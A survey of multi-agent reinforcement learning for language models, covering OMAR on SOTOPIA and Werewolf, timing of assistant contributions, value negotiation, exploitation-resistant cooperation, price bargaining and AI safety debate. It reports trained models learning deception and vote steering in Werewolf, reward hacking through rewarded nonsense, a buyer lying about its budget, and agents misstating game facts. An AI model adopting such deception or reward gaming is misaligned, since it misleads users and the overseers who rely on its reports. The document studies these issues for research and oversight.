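Ordinary PPO treats the conversation as one long string of tokens and passes credit for the final reward backwards through it. If 95% of the credit is passed back at each token, less than 5% remains after a 60-token message. Raising that share towards 100% preserves the credit, but it also adds random variation from hundreds of later tokens to each token's advantage. OMAR instead splits the credit calculation into two stages.

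In the first stage, each turn counts as a single step, and the value model's prediction at the turn's last token serves as its value. Suppose a participant takes three turns, the predictions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the final reward is 1. The method subtracts each prediction from the next one, and the last prediction from the reward, which gives −0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. A turn's advantage is its own difference plus a shrinking share of the later ones. If 90% carries back per turn, the advantages are

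- third turn: 0.4
- second turn: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66
- first turn: −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.39

The second stage treats each turn's advantage as a reward at the end of that turn and repeats the calculation over the turn's tokens. Credit now reaches the start of the conversation in three steps instead of a few hundred.

The second turn gets the most credit because the outlook improved after it. The first turn also gets credit because the conversation ended well, even though the outlook worsened after it. A poor turn in a successful conversation can therefore still receive a positive advantage, which caused problems later.

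### SOTOPIA: bargaining before a judge

The first experiment used SOTOPIA, an environment from 2023 in which two characters talk to each other, each with a personality, a goal and a secret. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on example conversations. They then trained it with OMAR on about 3,200 scenarios and held back 500 for testing. The model took over after at most two opening rounds and wrote up to five turns for each participant.

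GPT-5 then scored each character on seven criteria. It gave 0 to 10 points each for achieving the goal, being believable and gaining knowledge, −10 to 0 each for revealing secrets and breaking social rules, and −5 to 5 each for the effects on the relationship and on finances. The combined score was that character's reward.

Average scores in self-play are a poor measure of progress because the two sides' goals conflict in many scenarios, so one side's gain is often the other's loss. The team therefore had the trained model hold 100 conversations each with the original Qwen model and the model from *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which was trained from the same Qwen model but with rewards for single messages. OMAR's model did moderately better than both on the criteria that the team reported. Its lead was larger on five measures not used in training, including empathy, persuasion and the search for a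 compromise, where it was largest.

GPT-5 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-5 scores highly. The five extra measures don't rule this out, because they came from the same judge. The comparison with Sotopia-RL is also uneven, because that model learned from a different scorer. No people rated the conversations, though human ratings might not have settled the matter easily either. When *SOTOPIA* (2023) had several people rate the same conversations, their agreement was moderate, at 0.503 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

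The model can also earn reward for promises it never has to keep, because each episode ends with the conversation. In one conversation, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily. The trained model, playing Alex, suggests chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as strategic commitment, and between friends it would be a sensible compromise. An environment that continued into the next day could penalise broken promises.

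### Werewolf: winning by deceiving the group

SOTOPIA conversations have only two participants. The second experiment used Werewolf, a game that usually has six or nine players. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers don't know anyone else's role. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, can learn other players' roles. The players debate, then vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win by eliminating all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

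The team trained Qwen-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 3,200 examples. The basic reward depended on which side won, so it needed no judge. Each player on the winning side received 1 and each player on the losing side 0, with a 25% reduction for players the group had eliminated during the game. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% with the trained model.

This reward also strengthened concealment and vote manipulation. The trained model became better at posing as a villager when it played a werewolf, and it steered votes towards innocent players. In one game a werewolf claimed to be the last Seer and urged everyone to unite against the remaining wolves. Jiang and colleagues describe these behaviours as social intelligence, along with the villagers' skill at detecting them. They compared how often players who survived to the end and players who didn't showed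 each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Survivors | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf conceals its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf supports other werewolves | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects players with powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

The table shows which behaviours are associated with survival, but not how much they increased because of training. Causation may also run partly in the other direction, since a werewolf everyone already suspects has little chance of hiding.

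A model must deceive other players to play a werewolf well in Werewolf. But the same weights also play the villagers and could later run an assistant, and nothing in the reward limits deception to the game. The experiment didn't test whether the habit spreads to other conversations, and the question remains open.

A developer who wants to teach a model to read other players, with less practice in lying, could reward that skill directly. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards a player for how well it reads and influences the others, and uses the win rate only as a separate test. Its trained policy for the good side kept its improvements against models it hadn't faced in training, over 100 games with each. The reward still includes influence, but this policy learns it while playing the side that has less to hide.

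### A winner in every game

Without safeguards, OMAR's training failed easily. The small models repeated the game's instructions, copied other players, mixed languages or broke the required format, and still received rewards. The final reward depended only on the outcome, so a meaningless message from the winning side was rewarded too.

A zero-sum game makes this worse because someone always wins. If both sides in Werewolf write nonsense, the votes still eliminate players at random until one side wins, and each player on that side earns a reward of 1. The players can therefore get steadily worse without the developer seeing it in the reward curve, whereas a cooking team's score falls to zero if it stops making soup.

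Jiang and colleagues used three remedies. They first used supervised fine-tuning on good examples, which for Werewolf included games between human experts, to teach the model how players talk. In the training that followed, GPT-5 checked whether each message sounded natural, contained some reasoning, followed the format and avoided the known kinds of nonsense. A turn that failed received a turn-level reward of zero even if the player's side won. They also stopped a run when many turns failed these checks or when the model's choice of words kept getting more random.

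These measures qualify the paper's claim that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision. Human games shaped the starting point, and a second model's output determined which moves received credit. The third remedy, ending training before reward hacking takes over, only limits the damage. Jiang and colleagues say reward hacking remains a central problem and suggest that larger models may be less prone to these failures.

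*SocialRL* goes further in judging individual turns. A reward model writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each message, under six headings such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship. The weighting shifts from rapport towards the goal as the conversation goes on. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average goal achievement on one set of SOTOPIA scenarios was 52.3%, compared with 48.6% for Sotopia-RL's method. More frequent feedback makes it less likely that a bad turn is rewarded because the conversation ended well, but it also gives the policy many more chances to exploit the judge.

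### A room full of the same speaker

When one model plays everyone, the whole group shares its habits, and it can settle on private conventions, as the cooking agents trained by self-play did. The tests of OMAR on SOTOPIA paired the trained model with the model it had started from, a much more familiar partner than a person.

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. The models' versions contained far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and similar behaviours than the real conversations. When told to include these behaviours as often as people do, the models included them too often. Fine-tuning on human conversations mostly produced too much repetition.

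None of these models was trained with OMAR, so the study is only indirect evidence about OMAR. But if OMAR's group conversations are similarly smooth, the policy gets little practice at clearing up a misunderstanding or returning to a point after an interruption.

OMAR's design rules out some of this because everyone speaks at the same time in every turn. An accused player can't answer until the next turn, and nobody can choose to stay silent. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of when to speak to future work.

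### Learning whether to speak

A group assistant has to decide after every message whether to speak. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for teaching this decision, built from 16,000 questions and answers on Yahoo Answers. One GPT model invented a group that might discuss each question and chose what an assistant could usefully add, such as a correction, a definition or a summary of the different views. A second GPT model then wrote a conversation of at least 20 exchanges among the assistant and two to six people.

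In these transcripts the assistant usually speaks between one and three times. After each human message it doesn't reply to, it outputs a single symbol that stands for silence. The team cut the transcripts into 216,799 examples, each with up to eight recent messages and a label for whether the assistant should speak or stay silent. In 86% of the cases where it should speak, nobody has addressed it, so it can't rely on being addressed to know when to speak.

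Without training, most models interrupted often. Llama-3.1-8B spoke on 73.1% of the turns where it should have been silent. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 4.4%, but the model then missed 52.1% of the turns where it should have spoken. A model with 70 billion parameters still missed 48.8%, and two models with 1 and 3 billion parameters never spoke.

### The collapse into silence

Nama and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned Llama model with GRPO, using eight attempts at each example. In a typical random batch of 32 examples, the right choice was to stay silent in 28 and to speak in 4. The model quickly learned never to speak, which was right 87.5% of the time in such a batch.

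The policy couldn't recover because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and only one of eight attempts speaks, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 when speaking is correct and about −2.6 when it is wrong. The negative advantage can occur on seven times as many examples as the positive one, so the policy speaks less and less. Once all eight attempts are silent on every example, every advantage is zero, as with an office assistant that refuses everyone, and the policy stays silent.

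The remedy was to fill every batch with equal numbers of cases where the model should speak and cases where it should stay silent. A model that never speaks is then right only half the time, and the pressure towards silence no longer outweighs the pressure to speak.

### An asymmetric reward that favours silence

The reward has four parts. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. An unwanted interruption subtracts a further λ, which the team set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A well-timed contribution adds another 0.3 if GPT-4o-mini detects the kind of help needed at that point. An adjustment of at most 0.1 allows for speaking slightly early.

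With λ at 0.5, an unwanted interruption therefore costs 1.5 and a missed contribution 1. This asymmetry discourages speaking, which is odd in a reward meant to cure a model of speaking too rarely. The results on the test set, where silence is right 87% of the time, suggest that it wasn't the cure:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Unwanted interruptions | Missed contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.4% | 52.1% |
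| Then reinforcement learning, correct or wrong only (one run) | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning, full reward (same random seed) | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning, full reward (average of three runs) | 22.7% | 18.6% |

The symmetric part of the reward alone, with balanced batches, cut missed contributions from 52.1% to 20.1%, although Nama and colleagues credit the asymmetric reward with the drop. In the run with the same seed, the extra parts made the model somewhat more cautious. Changing λ also had little effect on missed contributions, which averaged between 18.6% and 21.8%.

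Balancing has this effect because it changes how often speaking appears to be right. Suppose that in a certain kind of ambiguous moment, an assistant should speak one time in five. Balanced batches make the cases where it should speak almost seven times as common relative to those where it should stay silent, so speaking is right about 63% of the time in training. A policy trained on this mix learns to speak at such moments, and does the same in ordinary conversations, where speaking at those moments is usually wrong.

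Reinforcement learning also makes the model interrupt much more often. In 100 ordinary turns, about 13 call for a contribution. The fine-tuned model makes about 6 of those contributions and interrupts about 4 times. After reinforcement learning with the full reward, the average run makes about 11 and interrupts about 20 times, so nearly two thirds of the times it speaks are interruptions. Its interruption rate is also more than double the 10% limit the team had set for deployment. Nama and colleagues consider this acceptable where missing a useful contribution does more harm than an interruption. They propose raising the probability threshold the finished model must reach before it speaks, which could correct for the artificial mix without new training.

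### When people would have wanted to hear it

When2Speak treats the places where a GPT model put the assistant's lines as the correct times to speak. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise such synthetic datasets, including When2Speak, for marking a single correct moment in conversations that no people took part in. For their own benchmark, PITCH, 89 people in groups of two to four planned trips or discussed research in 35 typed conversations. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, and marked the best place for each one and the range in which it would have been acceptable.

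The participants all chose the same best place for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% they all accepted at least one place. A reward based on a single correct turn would therefore often penalise timing that the whole group would have accepted.

Wang and colleagues gave 15 models a prewritten message and tested only when they chose to send it. When the models could read the whole conversation first, they picked a place that someone considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide turn by turn, this fell to 19.0%, and 46.4% of the messages came before anyone would have wanted them. Human outsiders also struggled when they made the same decisions live, matching an ideal place 23.7% of the time and sending the message too early in 39.7% of cases.

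In their written reasoning, the models nearly always justified speaking by saying the message was relevant. They considered waiting in only 0.14% of cases. When2Speak's small bonus for speaking one or two turns early could reinforce this habit, although PITCH tested only prompted models, none of them trained on When2Speak.

OMAR could also include a symbol for silence, so that each participant chooses in every turn whether to speak. The outcome of the conversation would then replace the labels. But in a game like Werewolf, a player who says nothing receives the same reward as the teammates who argued. The policy would not learn to speak up unless the value model could detect that the player's silence had made the team less likely to win.

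## Two agents with opposed values negotiate one answer

In SOTOPIA, one model played both characters, but each character received its own score. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), one model also plays both sides, as two agents with opposed values who must agree on a single answer to a moral dilemma. The two agents share one score for that answer.

### The dilemmas and the personas

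Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas as training material. Of these, 30% are high-stakes professional decisions, such as who gets a hospital's last ventilator; 40% involve friends and family; and 30% are everyday matters, such as a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas.

It also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, each a short instruction. In one pair, the first agent wants the cheapest option and the second wants to invest in premium resources. Some pairs hardly concern values. In one of these, the first agent wants the answer to be a formal memo and the second wants a friendly conversation. Each training episode combines a dilemma with a randomly chosen pair, so the personas may have nothing to do with the dilemma. Two agents deciding who gets the ventilator, for example, could disagree only about the tone of the answer.

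### How the dialogue runs and ends

Agent 1 is the policy and Agent 2 is a frozen copy of it. Both are prompted to stay true to their personas, consider each other's aims and increase "Collective Agency". This goal, from the team's earlier paper *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (2025), is the continual growth of everyone's ability to act. Its four aspects are knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality (the capacity to adapt and endure).

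After each round, in which both agents speak once, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed. Agreement means that both willingly accept the same concrete plan, though they may still be discussing details. Its instructions exclude giving in grudgingly, agreeing to disagree, and vague principles without specific actions. The dialogue ends when the agents agree or after seven rounds.

If the agents agree, Agent 1 writes a final answer that describes and justifies the solution. GPT-4o-mini then scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they don't agree, the reward is 0.

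### Which words the reward reaches

The policy attempts each dilemma eight times with the same two personas. Training minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ [min(ρᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ) − β D(π_θ, π_ref)]

where

- θ is the model's weights, i is one of the eight dialogues, t is a token in it, and N is the number of tokens in all eight;
- ρᵢₜ is the token's probability ratio, clipped with the limit ε as in PPO;
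- Âᵢ is the dialogue's GRPO advantage within the group of eight;
- D measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from a reference model π_ref, and β is the weight of this penalty, which the team set to 0.

The reward depends on the final answer, but the formula sums over only the tokens of the dialogue. Anantaprayoon and colleagues chose this because they wanted to improve the negotiation, and they regard writing the final answer as a simpler, summarising task. The formula doesn't separate the two agents' tokens, although the paper describes only Agent 1 as trainable.

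Suppose six dialogues score 4, one scores 2 and one ends without agreement. Their advantages are about +0.5, −0.9 and −2.3, respectively. Training discourages the deadlock, and any sound objection that led to it, far more than it discourages the poor agreement.

### What improved

The base model was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. On held-out dilemmas, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Training mainly made bad attempts rarer, since the lowest score in each group of attempts rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest approached the maximum of 5 by mid-training.

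The team compared the resulting model with the original Qwen model and a single-agent baseline. The baseline was the same Qwen model trained for Collective Agency on open-ended questions, such as planning a family holiday, and it scored its own answers. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a win counted only if it preferred the same answer both times. The table gives the share of these consistent verdicts that were wins when the models sampled their answers at random.

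| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, dilemmas | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |
| Single-agent against original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |

When the models always chose the most probable token, the lead over the original model shrank to 57.1%, 59.4% and 51.8%. General abilities changed little. The score for following instructions rose from 85.5% to 85.9%, and the score on difficult science questions fell from 28.6% to 26.6%. Scores on two mathematics tests rose by less than one question out of 30.

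The single-agent baseline became worse at resolving conflicts than the model it started from, so training for the goal alone wasn't enough. But the baseline also practised on different questions and had a different judge, so this result doesn't prove that negotiation made the difference. A fairer comparison would train a model to answer the same dilemmas directly, with the same judge. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the dialogue, the dilemmas and the personas.

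No people took part in the evaluation, and the two model judges often disagreed. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 answers on the scale used in training, its scores matched GPT-4o-mini's only 28% of the time, with a correlation of 0.24. GPT-5.2 matched its own earlier scores 91% of the time. The team argues that GPT-5.2's average score rises with GPT-4o-mini's, and that GRPO needs only the ranking. But GPT-5.2's averages were 3.42 for answers that GPT-4o-mini scored 4, and 3.58 for those it scored 5. If GPT-4o-mini gives half the attempts in a group a 4 and the other half a 5, GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and +1, despite the small difference between GPT-5.2's averages. The win rates are better evidence because GPT-5.2 played no part in the training, but they still measure only which answers a model picks.

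### The therapist's dilemma

In one test case, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting it would breach confidentiality and end the therapist's career. Agent A must honour confidentiality, and Agent B must pursue justice for the innocent prisoner.

Agent A first suggests looking for a legal way to act, such as an anonymous report. Agent B proposes that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, as an act of restitution. Agent A welcomes this because the client stays in control. Agent B then adds legal advice and a way to report anonymously, and asks whether to finalise the plan. The final answer keeps the voluntary confession but drops the anonymous report. According to that answer, the prisoner will be exonerated and neither value has to be compromised.

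The answer doesn't cover the hard case, in which the client refuses, so the therapist would presumably stay silent and the prisoner would stay in prison. Agent B, which was assigned to pursue justice, proposed this solution in its first message. GPT-5.2 nevertheless preferred the answer to both alternatives and called it a realistic synthesis. It criticised the original model's answer for promising to ensure exoneration, although the winning answer makes the same promise.

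### Compromise, surrender and vague formulas

The reward can probably detect an entirely vague agreement, because both judges are told to look for concrete action. But the therapist's case shows that a plan can be specific about the easy part of a problem while leaving out the hard part.

An agent's surrender is harder to detect. The judge that checks for agreement reads only the latest exchange, so it can spot a grudging "fine, whatever" but not an agent that politely gives up its position. The paper describes the scoring judge as reading the whole dialogue, but the printed prompt includes only the question, the personas and the final answer. The rubric covers the four aspects of Collective Agency, not whether each persona got what it wanted. Both agents share one score, so an agent loses nothing by abandoning its value in the first round. The fall in the number of rounds could therefore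 come from better negotiation or quicker surrender, and the paper warns of premature compromise.

A good compromise may even score badly. Under the rubric, compromise means that everyone loses a little, and the judge should reward "synthesis", in which everyone gains. When two patients need the same ventilator, one has to go without. If the agents admit this in their answer, they risk a lower score than if they claim to satisfy everyone.

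Agreement is also a weak sign of quality in negotiations where a program can measure each side's gain. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five models as buyers and sellers negotiating prices along with terms such as delivery and returns. At most 8.2% of the negotiations ran out of time, but the agreed contracts left 33% to 43% of the possible joint gain unused. A developer could discourage either agent from giving in by scoring the answer once for each persona and using the lower score as the reward.

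### What the agreement shows about people

Even separate scores would measure only a model's estimate of what each persona wants. For example, someone who cares deeply about wrongful imprisonment might insist that the therapist report the crime if the client refuses, but the simulated advocate never raised this. Both sides ran on the same weights, both were told to accommodate the other, and they agreed in about nine out of ten cases before any training, so their agreement shows that one model can find wording it accepts from two starting points.

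This could still help someone who wants suggestions for resolving a dispute. To learn whether people with those values would accept the answer, the team would have to ask them. The DeepMind researchers did this with statements selected using predictions of how participants would rate them. Anantaprayoon and colleagues say such systems should support decisions rather than make them.

### Cooperation with a partner who exploits it

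Agents with separate rewards have a reason to defend their interests, and sometimes to exploit their partner. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on three games with these incentives. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

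The best joint strategy is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player 50 points per round on average. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the player who values them more and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 points per round.

When each agent learned from its own reward with GRPO, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned a greedy strategy of reporting their hands honestly and then asking for all the coins. Piche and colleagues trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards instead, and others with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows the average points per round for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

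| Training | With a copy of itself | With a greedy agent | The greedy agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but this cooperation didn't survive a greedy partner. Advantage Alignment makes cooperation depend on how the partner has behaved. It replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

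A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ, summed over all earlier times k

Here A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and giving up coins has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to +1, the total is +0.5 and training encourages giving up the coins. If they add up to −1, the total is −1.5 and training discourages it. The agent learns to cooperate with partners who treat it well and to punish those who don't.

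A greedy partner earns only 30 points from an Advantage Alignment agent, less than the 41.6 that two such agents earn together. When the team froze the Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible from it, the new agent learned to cooperate. The team used the same procedure against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, and the new agent learned to exploit it. This agent sometimes misstated which hand had won, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim.

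The protection is incomplete. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1, and two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. With a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text. *Learning to Negotiate* most resembles training on the sum of both agents' rewards, since one score covers both sides. It reports no test against a partner who lies or refuses to compromise.

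### Bargaining for a larger share

A model trained to bargain for itself can gain by creating more value or by taking it from the other side. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used GRPO to train models as sellers negotiating contracts of seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. On others, both sides can gain if each concedes what matters less to it. The reward is the seller's own utility, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there is no deal, with small deductions for bad formatting or slow negotiation.

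The test buyers were two models that the sellers hadn't negotiated with in training. In deals that both the trained and untrained versions closed, training raised the 31-billion-parameter seller's utility by 0.078 and lowered the buyer's by 0.072, so the total barely changed. With a learning rate three times as high, the seller gained 0.080, the buyer lost 0.039 and the total rose by about 0.04. The reward can't distinguish these two outcomes because it doesn't include the buyer's utility. Each version was trained only once.

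The reward also doesn't depend on honesty. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products for as little as possible. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and the price is P, the reward for a deal is (B − P)/|B − C|. In the deals they closed, the untrained model captured 24% of the available savings and the trained model captured 84%. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but claimed that it could pay no more than $30, and it got the product for that price. It also kept a positive average reward against sellers who begged, insulted it or barely lowered their prices.

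In some of these cases, the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, so any deal earns a negative reward and walking away earns 0. The buyer can therefore learn that some negotiations should fail. In *Learning to Negotiate*, failing to agree always earns the lowest possible score, even if neither side could honestly accept the other's plan.

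## Two agents argue opposite sides before a judge

In debate, two agents defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, whereas the agents in *Learning to Negotiate* earned nothing unless they agreed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this game to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. The only principal is the person who wants a correct answer.

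### The rules and the reward

Both agents see the question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

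If p is the judge's final probability for Alice's answer, the rewards are

- Alice: p
- Bob: 1 − p

The two agents' rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting ½ from each makes the total zero without changing what either agent should do, so this is a zero-sum game. Suppose the judge starts with p at 0.2 because Bali sounds warmer. The passport objection raises p to 0.9 and Bob's reply lowers it to 0.3, so Alice earns 0.3 and Bob earns 0.7. Only the final probability counts, so an impressive objection earns little if the other side has a good answer to it.

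The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose an agent can choose which answer to defend. If a true answer earns 0.7 after the opponent's best objections and a false one earns 0.2, training encourages honesty. If the judge finds a skilful lie more convincing than its refutation, lying earns more and the same training encourages it. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium of the game, but they treat the claim about lying as something to test in each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon cautioned that the claim may fail for statements that are hard to check, and that people may judge badly when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

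### How a short debate can settle a large question

A debate doesn't have to cover every argument. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

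Irving and colleagues use this kind of argument to compare debate with classes of problems in computer science. Their idealised judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can directly check answers to problems in NP. If two perfect players debate before it, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to need exponential time but only modest memory. The result assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong.

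Their only experiment was much simpler. Two agents disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed single pixels to a classifier that couldn't see the rest. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't falsify them. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Judges who can't see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story and defended different answers, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The judge couldn't read the story. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly.

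The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

| What the judge receives | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model judge knew essentially nothing about the stories beforehand. With the full text it scored 92.5%.

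Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, without changing their weights. In best-of-16 sampling, the debater writes 16 versions of an argument and another model selects the one most likely to persuade the judge. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

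Selecting arguments, like selecting among the DeepMind mediators' 16 drafts, gives the system less room to exploit the judge's mistakes than training the weights would, so this result didn't show that debate would still work after training.

### Training debaters by self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate copies of itself about the same kind of story. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human judgments of debates to make its stated probabilities more reliable.

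Whenever the debater in training was due to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The procedure continued the debate from each one, and the speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in that side. A modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers, then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

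P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and γ was 7. If the speeches earn 0.7 and 0.5, P is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. If they earn 0.51 and 0.50, P is only 0.52. Ordinary DPO would treat both as simple wins for the first speech.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the trained version debated (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training never used the correct answers. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

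Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with stronger forms of consultancy to find out which parts of debate help the judge. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge scored 68% with one consultant. It scored 72% when the team averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, and 75% when it read both consultants' speeches together. With debate, where each side could also reply to the other, it scored 77%. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates. These results only weakly support the original proposal for debate, in which refutation was expected to provide most of the benefit.

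Training against an opponent seemed to change what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant. When the team replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the ranking of debaters by win rate stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.98), but the ranking of consultants changed much more (0.51), which suggests the consultants had learned habits that worked mainly on the original judge.

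### Judges who lack skill

A judge who can't see a story can settle a question about it with a single verified quotation, but someone supervising a stronger AI system may have all the relevant information and still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote an answer, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker judge that saw both the problem and the answer decided whether the answer was correct. The game wasn't zero-sum, because the critic was free to agree, and no model was trained.

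The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much higher the judge scored with the critic than under consultancy. The score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
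| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the changes of 1.4 and −0.2 points weren't significant. Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checks the criticism instead of accepting it or dismissing it as one more opinion. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, which is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces the mistake. Where it didn't help, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Removing the later rebuttals again made no measurable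 difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in an update that adds a mathematics test, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge, but under either description debate doesn't help a judge who doesn't know how to use it.

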